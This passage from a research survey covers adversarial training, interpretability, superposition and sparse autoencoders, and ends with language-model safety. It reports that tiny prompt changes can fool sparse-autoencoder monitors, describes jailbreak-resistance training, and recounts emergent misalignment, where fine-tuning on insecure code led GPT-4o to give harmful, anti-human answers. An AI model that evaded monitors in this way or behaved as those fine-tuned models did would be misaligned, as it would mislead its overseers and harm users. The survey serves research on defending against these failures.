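The perturbations must therefore contain patterns, invisible to people, that help classify real photographs. Gabriel Goh found that robust features could also leak into the perturbed images and account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned the visible features would then do worse on normal images, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes.

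Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. A network trained normally on the resulting images was fairly accurate and much more robust than usual. But the adversarially trained network had in effect chosen which features to keep, so the method still depended on adversarial training and only passed its robustness on to a new network.

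These experiments show that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples, but they don't rule out other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours an explanation based on overlapping features.

If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognize, a picture that explains its output by showing only recognizable things must leave out part of what the network uses. The noisy gradient of an ordinary network may then be an accurate picture of a model that people can't read, and making the gradient readable requires changing the model.

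A two-input problem based on their theory shows how adversarial training can do this. The average input is (1, 0.1) in one class and (−1, −0.1) in the other. Within each class, the inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both inputs are equally informative, but a change of only 0.2 moves the second from one class's average to the other's. The best ordinary classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives weights of (1, 10). Its gradient is 79 degrees from the line between the class averages.

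Robust training has the same effect as assuming larger variances, which matters most for the input with a small variance. At one setting of the strength in the formula, the weights become about (0.84, 0.73) and the angle falls to 35 degrees. Following the gradient now leads more directly towards the other class, which would explain why large changes to a robust network's images look like that class.

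### Inverting and editing images

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied a network's activations just before the final scores. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activations matched those of a second photograph. With an ordinary 50-layer network, the result still looked like the first photograph. Two images with nothing visible in common could therefore produce almost identical activations.

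With an adversarially trained network, the adjusted image came to resemble the second photograph. This happened even when the starting image was random noise or the second photograph belonged to a class absent from training. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the pixels could change, this network's activations for the two images came close to matching only if the allowed changes were much larger than the perturbations used in training.

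Researchers adjusted images to increase a single activation in a network. In an ordinary network, this mostly produced unrecognizable patterns. In a robust network, increasing a given activation produced the same recognizable feature from different starting images, so the researchers could add a chosen feature to a photograph using only the classifier.

Apart from the distance measurement, most of this evidence is example pictures. It strongly suggests that robust activations preserve more of what people see, but it is weaker evidence that each activation stands for one thing.

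### Transfer to new tasks

If robust features are better in general, they should also help with tasks the network wasn't trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this on twelve image datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They either froze an ImageNet network and trained only a new final layer on its features, or fine-tuned all its weights.

| Collection | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
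|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all twelve | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The robust networks did better on average, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. With frozen features, the average gain across all twelve datasets was 5.2 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. With fine-tuning, which usually gives the better classifier, the average gain across all twelve was less than one point.

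Image resolution probably explains much of the difference between datasets. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they lack fine detail even when enlarged for an ImageNet network, and robust networks rely less on such detail. The best perturbation size for adversarial training was also much larger for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than for the other ten datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best perturbation sizes became much more similar.

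Robustness may still have a benefit of its own. Among networks trained against perturbations of the same size, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, so robustness and accuracy seem to contribute separately to transfer. But the best perturbation size varies with the task and has to be searched for. Robustness also helps only when there are labelled examples from the new task. Without them, the adversarially trained networks in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues did not do significantly better on new kinds of image.

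### Whether clearer pictures are more faithful

A picture of a network's decision can be clear without being faithful, that is, without showing what the network used. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite two older explanation methods whose sharp pictures partly reconstruct the image and have little to do with the decision. They therefore measured how faithful the gradients of robust networks are.

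"Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability" (2019) tested whether adversarial training makes a network's gradients better at identifying important pixels. The first test ranked the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by gradient size, blanked out the highest-ranked ones, and trained new networks on what remained. If the gradient had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after blanking pixels at random. The second test blanked the lowest-ranked pixels instead and measured how much accuracy survived. Networks trained against stronger attacks generally gave better rankings, except in the second test when the plain gradient was used with networks trained against attacks limited by Euclidean distance. The adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images as their rankings improved.

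This test gives better evidence than judging pictures by eye, but it measures faithfulness only indirectly. Because it trains new networks, it shows which pixels contain information about the class, but the original network may have used other pixels. A picture that outlined the object would score well for almost any network.

Part of the clarity comes from the attack's definition of distance. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, asked why the gradients of robust networks are so often sparse, with values near zero for most pixels. A linear classifier shows the reason. For the input (2, 1), weights of (3.5, 0) and (2.8, 1.4) both give a score of 7. These are the scores after an attack of size 0.5:

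| Weights | Per-pixel attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0) | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| (2.8, 1.4) | 4.90 | 5.43 |

Training against per-pixel attacks favours the first classifier, which ignores the second input altogether. Training against Euclidean attacks favours the one that uses both.

Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer. As data and width grow without bound and perturbations shrink to zero, a close variant of per-pixel adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances small gradients against low complexity. Gradient size here is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which favours sparse gradients. In experiments with 18-layer and 50-layer networks, gradients became sparser as the per-pixel limit grew, starting at limits too small to reduce accuracy much. Adversarial training with a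 Euclidean limit did not increase Hoyer sparsity, their second measure.

A linear classifier's gradient is its weights, so both pictures in the example are perfectly faithful, and the sparser one belongs to a classifier that uses less of the input. For deep networks, Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity but not faithfulness. They also cite 2026 work by Bhusal and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made such pictures sparser and more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable relative to the output.

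### Whether people understand the network better

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, directly tested how well people understood individual units in nine models, one of which was an adversarially trained 50-layer network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then tried to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses.

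The result depended on the kind of example images. Participants who saw synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly or weakly as possible, understood the robust network's units significantly better than those of the ordinary 50-layer network, and better than those of every other model except the much older GoogLeNet. This supports Engstrom's finding that robust networks produce clearer images of their features.

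Other participants saw real photographs, which helped far more with every model, including the robust one. These participants scored around 80%, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Adversarial training therefore improved one tool for studying units, but it helped little when people used photographs, which worked better.

The experiment tested only one robust network and examined units one at a time, so it could have missed features spread over many units. The task was also easy, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation. Scores fell sharply for an ordinary network and a CLIP network when the photographs produced less extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues did not repeat this harder version with the robust network, whose scores might have fallen more or less than those of the other two.

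Good performance under attack may be a poor guide to a network's internal features. For *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits and measured how far an attack moved their internal activations. The training method that lost the least accuracy under its own attack also had the least stable activations.

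Much of this reversal probably comes from differences in how damaging the attacks were. At the same nominal strength, the attack used to train this method lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while another attack lowered it by 23.2. Under the strongest version of that second attack, the network that had seemed best lost 72.1 points and a network trained against that attack lost only 32.6, which agrees with the ranking by stability. In every combination tested, adversarial training left the activations at least as stable as ordinary training did.

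### From readable gradients back to robustness

If robust networks have readable gradients, training for readable gradients might make a network robust. Ganz and colleagues trained networks without perturbed images, adding a penalty for differences between the direction of each class's gradient and a target direction. In the simplest version, the target pointed from the training image towards one arbitrary image of the class. The most elaborate version took its targets from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In doing so, it learns which changes make an image look more like a given class.

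The table shows the accuracy of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Both attacks come from AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean images | Euclidean attack, 0.5 | Per-pixel attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
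| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

A heavier penalty made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. When trained on only 5,000 images from another collection, the diffusion version was more accurate and more robust than adversarial training. Adding the penalty to adversarial training brought further gains of 0.9 to 5.3 points under attack.

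Ganz and colleagues intervened on the gradients, so their results are good evidence that gradient direction affects robustness. It is less clear that the gradients help because they are readable. One arbitrary image per class is a crude guide to what people find meaningful, yet it produced most of the robustness to Euclidean attacks. Any gradient that points roughly towards another class may be enough, since an attacker who follows it has to make a large, visible change.

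A stronger claim, that readable gradients are sufficient for robustness, has failed. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence whose gradients also looked meaningful to people, and presented it as robust to standard attacks. The defence adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers, using a rule meant to prevent any one layer from determining the output.

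*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining predictions hid the gradients an attack needs, much as in the defences that failed in 2018. Standard adaptive attacks then removed most of the apparent robustness. Interpretable gradients had made the original result more convincing, but they can come from the defence's own processing. For example, using low-resolution copies of an image favours broad, smooth changes over fine noise.

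*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation for why robust models usually have gradients that people can read. Some perturbations turn a photograph into another plausible photograph, and others turn it into an image no camera would produce. A network that ignores the implausible changes has a gradient made up mostly of plausible ones, which people can read. The paper distinguishes weak robustness, excessive robustness and a level in between that matches the best possible classifier. These levels affect readability and accuracy differently, so more robustness doesn't necessarily make gradients more readable.

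### Side effects on other risks

The best-known drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. In Ganz's experiments, it fell from 93.6% to between 82.5% and 86.8%. But Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by acting as a form of data augmentation, most clearly for handwritten digits. The benefit disappeared as they added data.

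Adversarial training can also make a network reveal more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set, which can matter for data such as medical records. Liwei Song and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial defences increased the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. A plausible reason is that the network has to fit a neighbourhood around each training image, so each image has more influence on the trained network.

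Adversarial training also makes error rates less equal between classes. Han Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that an adversarially trained 18-layer network correctly classified 93% of clean car images and 67% of those under attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. A user whose images belong mostly to the harder classes therefore gets much less protection than the average accuracy under attack suggests.

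Vasisht Duddu and colleagues collected many such interactions in a 2023 survey and proposed that overfitting and memorization underlie a large part of them. If they are right, a defence that makes a network memorize more will tend to worsen privacy. Amulet, a software library that members of the same group released in 2025, lets researchers apply a defence and measure its effects on other risks. Such testing is a useful check on any claim that one fix solves many problems, because the inventors of a defence usually measure only the fault they set out to fix.

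### Scaling

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from Mądry's 46% with larger networks, better training and millions of generated images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% at the same per-pixel limit of 8/255. The true improvement is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because the standard attacks have also become stronger.

They also fitted a scaling law that predicts robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The law predicts that accuracy will grow slowly from here and plateau near 90%, so more computation alone would not produce a perfectly robust classifier.

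Part of that limit comes from the test, because some perturbations changed these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson's group showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. A classifier could score 100% only by giving some answers that people consider wrong. The gap between 74% and 90% is still a weakness, and by this law closing it would take impractical amounts of computation.

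The original claim for adversarial training has therefore held within limits. Adversarial training makes image classifiers much harder to fool with the kind of perturbation used in training, and it has survived far more attempts to break it than other early defenses did. But even on small photographs sorted into ten classes, the best network in Bartoldson's study failed on about a quarter of images.

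### Language models

The min-max objective is harder to apply to text than to images. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. It can only be replaced by another word, and no simple distance measures whether the meaning has stayed the same. Searching for the worst prompt at every training step also takes a lot of computation.

In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it has learned to refuse. They avoided searching for adversarial prompts by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Embeddings can be adjusted with gradients, just as pixels can. This training made models with up to seven billion weights more resistant to several attacks that use real text, while largely preserving their usefulness. The perturbed embeddings need not correspond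 to actual words, so this transfer to real prompts was not guaranteed.

Models that accept images inherit the older problem as well, as the attacks by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues on commercial systems showed.

The interpretability benefits have not carried over to language models in the same way. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from image classifiers, where a gradient has the same form as the input, so people can judge it by eye. A language model's gradient is a list of numbers for each word's embedding, and moving an embedding along it leads to points between words that nobody can read.

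## Superposition as a common cause, from 2022 to 2026

Adversarial training seems to make image classifiers both harder to fool and easier to interpret, which suggests that vulnerability to attack and poor interpretability share a cause. Since 2022 the leading candidate has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If overlap is the cause, reducing it should make a network both more interpretable and more robust.

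The idea assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has to hold three features, and training places them 120 degrees apart, each with length 1. The activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ the reading of the first feature is

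a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the network recovers the features exactly. If all three are present at full strength, every reading is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as if no features were present. An attacker who can add the second and third features can therefore reduce the first feature's reading to zero without changing the feature itself.

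Superposition works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Language models probably have many features at least this sparse, such as facts about people their training text rarely mentions.

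Overlap also makes single neurons hard to interpret. When a layer has more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Readable and robust at once

An attacker who can make only a limited change to the feature strengths can spread it over all the features that overlap with the target. In the three-feature example, a change of total length 0.1 shifts the first reading by up to 0.1 × √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.12, compared with 0.1 if there were no overlap. The effect is mild here, but it grows with the number of overlapping features. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 800 others, a change of the same length shifts its reading by up to 0.1 × √(1 + 800 × 0.01) = 0.3.

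Elhage's group measured vulnerability to adversarial attacks in their small networks, using perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The group wrote that a "superposition maximalist" could explain much else about adversarial examples. On that view, robust networks would be less accurate because they have room for fewer features, and more readable because those features overlap less. Attacks would transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. But the group hesitated to say how far any of this applied to real networks, and noted that good explanations without superposition already existed.

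"Toy Models of Superposition" was motivated mainly by safety. A complete list of a model's features could help show that the model contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, for example, or reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. The paper counts any method that produces such a list as a solution to superposition, whether it trains a model without overlap or decodes the overlap afterwards. Decoding leaves the model unchanged, so it might make the model readable but can't make it robust. Training without overlap could be a single fix for both problems, but in the toy networks, the simple penalty on activations that removed superposition also raised the loss.

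### Does overlap cause vulnerability?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, since sparser data produce more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack Elhage's group had used.

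Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure robustness, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this side effect should make the sparser networks look more robust, but those networks looked less robust. Their next experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

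Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which turn a layer's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuild the activations from that list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis inferred that the robust networks had less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much within those dimensions.

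They also found that an attack with many small steps raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. An attack that exploits overlap should do this, but any attack that pushes the activations far from their usual values might do it too.

Even if the autoencoder is a fair measure of superposition, the ResNet18 experiment shows only that robustness affects superposition. For reducing superposition to make models more robust, superposition must also affect robustness, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

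Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but got a different answer. They measured each feature's share of the total activation and computed the "effective" number of features as the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four features count as 4 if their shares are equal, but as about 2.6 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. They then divided the effective number of features by the number of neurons to measure superposition. In toy networks, where the true amount of superposition is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

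Bereska's group found that adversarial training sometimes increased superposition, although it should always reduce it if superposition causes vulnerability. The effect depended on how hard the task was for the network. Adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features with two classes of simple images, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

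The result for the deep layers fits the theory least well, because the network became more robust while those layers represented more features. It also fits poorly with Gorton and Lewis's evidence from the same architecture, though the two studies used different images, attacks and measures. The theory could still hold, because a wide layer may have enough dimensions to represent more features without more overlap. Most of the robustness results are ratios to an ordinary network, which don't show whether a layer had run out of dimensions. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder and are best used for comparisons, and they leave the causal question open.

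### Predicting attacks from overlap

Features can overlap without making errors possible. Suppose each of the three features at 120 degrees is the evidence for a different class, and the network picks the class with the highest reading. The first reading minus the second is 1.5 × (a₁ − a₂), and the same holds for the other pairs, so the network always ranks the classes correctly and no adversarial example exists.

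The result is different with four classes arranged in the plane as two opposite pairs, because an attacker can change the answer by adding evidence for a class that is neither the original nor the new answer. If the third class lies opposite the first and the fourth opposite the second, the first two readings are a₁ − a₃ and a₂ − a₄. For evidence of (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the network correctly picks the first class. Raising the evidence for the third class to 0.3 lowers the first reading to 0.7, so the network picks the second class even though the first still has the most evidence.

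Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for linear networks of this kind. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker subtracts class 1's direction from class 2's, then changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction with the difference. For the two opposite pairs, the attacker lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raises it for classes 2 and 3 by the same amount.

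Projected gradient descent found attacks very close to this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

The theory also explained why attacks on one network can work on another. With seven classes in two dimensions and independent inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks worked.

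For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. They compared each successful attack's effect on the scores with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high value is partly due to arithmetic, because in a two-dimensional layer all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that moves two of the scores largely determines the other eight.

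Networks can also develop a bottleneck that nobody designed. In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensionality of the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, may therefore increase overlap.

Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional version, where overlap between classes did little to predict the form of the attacks. Overlap in the last layer therefore can't be the whole explanation, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson's group concludes that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. "Enough" here means that superposition can cause vulnerability without another fault, but some overlapping arrangements are harmless, as the three-class example shows.

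Reducing overlap between features has improved robustness in toy networks, but whether it does so in real ones is still an open question. To settle it, researchers would need to reduce overlap throughout an ordinary network while keeping its accuracy roughly constant, then test the network with an adaptive attack.

### Features with a single meaning

Most practical work has tried to decode superposition instead of preventing it. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on a model's activations, hoping that each resulting feature will have a single meaning. The method scales well, and by 2024 Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had obtained similar results with GPT-4.

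Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond Interpretability* whether such features have benefits besides readability. They trained ResNet-18 without labels on images from 100 ImageNet classes, froze its features and trained a simple classifier on top. They then replaced the features with those of a sparse autoencoder, or retrained the network under a rule that features can't be negative, which makes many of them zero. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

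| Test | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct training labels | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| Stylized images | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Corrupted images | 31.7% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

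The gain with wrong labels is large, but the gains on sketches, stylized images and corrupted images are at most 2.2 points. The tests didn't include adversarial examples, the fault that superposition is supposed to explain.

It is also doubtful that the gains came from features having single meanings. The group scored each feature by the share of the images activating it that belonged to its most common class. The average score was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the autoencoder's and 12.3% for the non-negative ones. The latter two kinds were more specific than ordinary features, but most were far from responding to only one class. They were also sparser, which may by itself make it harder for a classifier to memorize wrong labels.

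Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. With a tenth of the training images, the non-negative version fitted those images less well than ordinary fine-tuning (83.6% against 88.5%) but did better on new ones (52.9% against 49.2%). Many forms of regularization would have this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also built a sparse version of LoRA and used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model trained to avoid harmful answers. After fine-tuning on film reviews, an automatic judge gave the model's answers an average harm score of 3.5, compared with 7.9 with ordinary LoRA and 4.8 before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two versions of LoRA led to almost the same scores, 6.0 and 6.1. The group again measured the share of activations that were zero but not what the features meant.

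Features that look clear to people may not be reliable enough for safety work. In a 2026 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Aaron Li and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which were meant to make models less opaque, are themselves vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Tiny changes to a prompt could manipulate which concepts a sparse autoencoder showed as active, and in most of their scenarios the language model's own activations hardly changed. An attacker could therefore mislead a monitor built on these concepts without much affecting the model being monitored.

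Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another setback in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from training. Classifiers that used a few sparse-autoencoder features generalized worse than a linear classifier trained on the model's raw activations. The team then deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders. This result counts against using sparse autoencoders to detect faults that already have labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using them to find faults that nobody has named, which was the use Elhage's group had in mind.

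### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce badly organized representations, whether or not the network has enough dimensions. It describes these representations as fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, the network stores one concept as several disconnected copies. For example, it might use separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, so learning a better method in one subject would not help in the other. In an entangled representation, unrelated concepts interfere, so changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the trees behind the person.

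They expect this to harm creativity, the ability to keep learning, and generalization where training data are scarce. If they are right, a well-organized representation would improve all three.

Kumar's group drew its evidence from very small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Each network draws a single picture, and the activity of each hidden unit can also be shown as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by choosing which variants to develop further. The group trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Although the final pictures match, the evolved network's hidden units build the skull from orderly parts, while the trained network's form a disorganized patchwork. Varying the evolved network's weights also changed the underlying concepts in the picture far more cleanly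 than varying the trained network's.

The comparison shows that a network can produce good output without a tidy internal structure. But because the two networks draw the same picture, the experiment can't show that one generalizes better than the other on that task. An advantage could appear only when someone changes the weights, as with flatness and fine-tuning. For large models, the link to generalization is so far an analogy.

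The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because the two networks' histories differ in several ways. The evolved network grew gradually, under human selection and without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone or offer a remedy, and they present their paper as the start of a discussion. The work on disentanglement gives a reason for caution, since networks given perfectly separated factors still often failed on new combinations of them.

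### The neural uncertainty principle

The most ambitious of these proposals came in March 2026, when Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Beyond Interpretability*) published a trade-off meant to explain both adversarial examples and hallucination. They borrow an inequality from quantum mechanics that limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined, replacing position with the input and momentum with the gradient of the loss.

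The basic idea is easier to see with one input and no quantum notation. Suppose a network's loss is high only in a narrow band of inputs. The loss then has to rise and fall steeply across the band. If s is the standard deviation of the inputs, weighted by the square of their loss, the typical slope of the loss divided by its typical height is at least 1/(2s). For s = 0.1 this ratio is at least 5, and for s = 0.01 it is at least 50. A classifier that confines its errors to a thin layer around the decision boundary must therefore be very sensitive there. (Both typical values are root mean squares over all possible inputs.)

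The inequality holds for any smooth loss with a finite spread, so it can't by itself explain why some networks are more fragile than others. That depends on how close each network comes to the limit, which the experiments measure only indirectly, using the absolute cosine between an input and the gradient of its loss. This cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. For an input of (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, −1), the cosine is 0. If the zero point for the first coordinate is moved down by one unit, the same input becomes (2, 1) and the cosine becomes 0.32, although the network's behaviour is the same.

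In image classifiers, the average cosine fell during training for images that the network classified correctly and stayed higher for those it got wrong. The group tested whether lowering the cosine makes a network robust by training networks on images in which they had partly replaced the pixels that contributed most to it. Another version added a penalty on the spread of the class scores and a smaller consistency term. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each colour value by at most 8/255. The first two attacks follow the gradient of the usual classification loss. The third uses a ratio of differences between scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is extremely confident.

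| Training | Clean images | PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 74.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| Masking | 85.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| Masking and score penalty | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |

Masking alone looks far better than adversarial training under the first two attacks, but the third reduces its accuracy to 1.3%. The group thinks this suggests that different attacks exploit different channels. But a robust network has to withstand all of them, and defences that merely made the usual gradient useless have shown the same pattern.

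The combined version is more promising, at least on this network. Its worst result was 36.9%, not far below the 42.3% for adversarial training, and it had much higher accuracy on clean images and took about a third of the training time. It did less well on a small vision transformer, where its worst result was 14.6%, compared with 32.5% for adversarial training. An adaptive attack might lower the figures further. The score penalty acts on the output rather than the cosine, so its success is weak evidence for the principle.

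In language models, a low cosine is supposed to warn that the prompt constrains the answer too little. The group computed the cosine for 500 undergraduate mathematics problems before a model with seven billion weights began its answer to each. Five other language models then judged whether the answers contained confident errors. A prompt that led to such errors had a lower cosine than one that led to a clean answer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler signal, the gap between the model's scores for possible next tokens in the prompt, did almost as well, at 68.5%. The 95% interval for the cosine runs from 58% to 79%, so the experiment can't show which signal is better.

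The test also counted wrong steps and wrong final answers as hallucinations, so it may have measured how hard the problems were as much as a tendency to invent facts. The evidence for a common cause is therefore a partly successful defence for images and a modest warning signal for one language model.

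## One character trait behind many behaviours of language models, 2025 to 2026

The newest proposal for solving many safety problems at once is to train a language model to have one broad trait, such as good character, which should make it behave well even in situations its training never covered. This would be very useful because developers can't list every situation an assistant will meet. But good behaviours could also improve together because the model has learned many separate habits at once, in which case fixing one habit wouldn't fix the others.

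The first strong evidence for a common trait came from an experiment that made a model worse.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

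The main test had eight open-ended questions. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

As a control, Betley's group fine-tuned models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These models also learned to write insecure code, but the group found no broad misalignment in them. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that the effect differs from an ordinary jailbreak, since the affected models can still refuse directly harmful requests.

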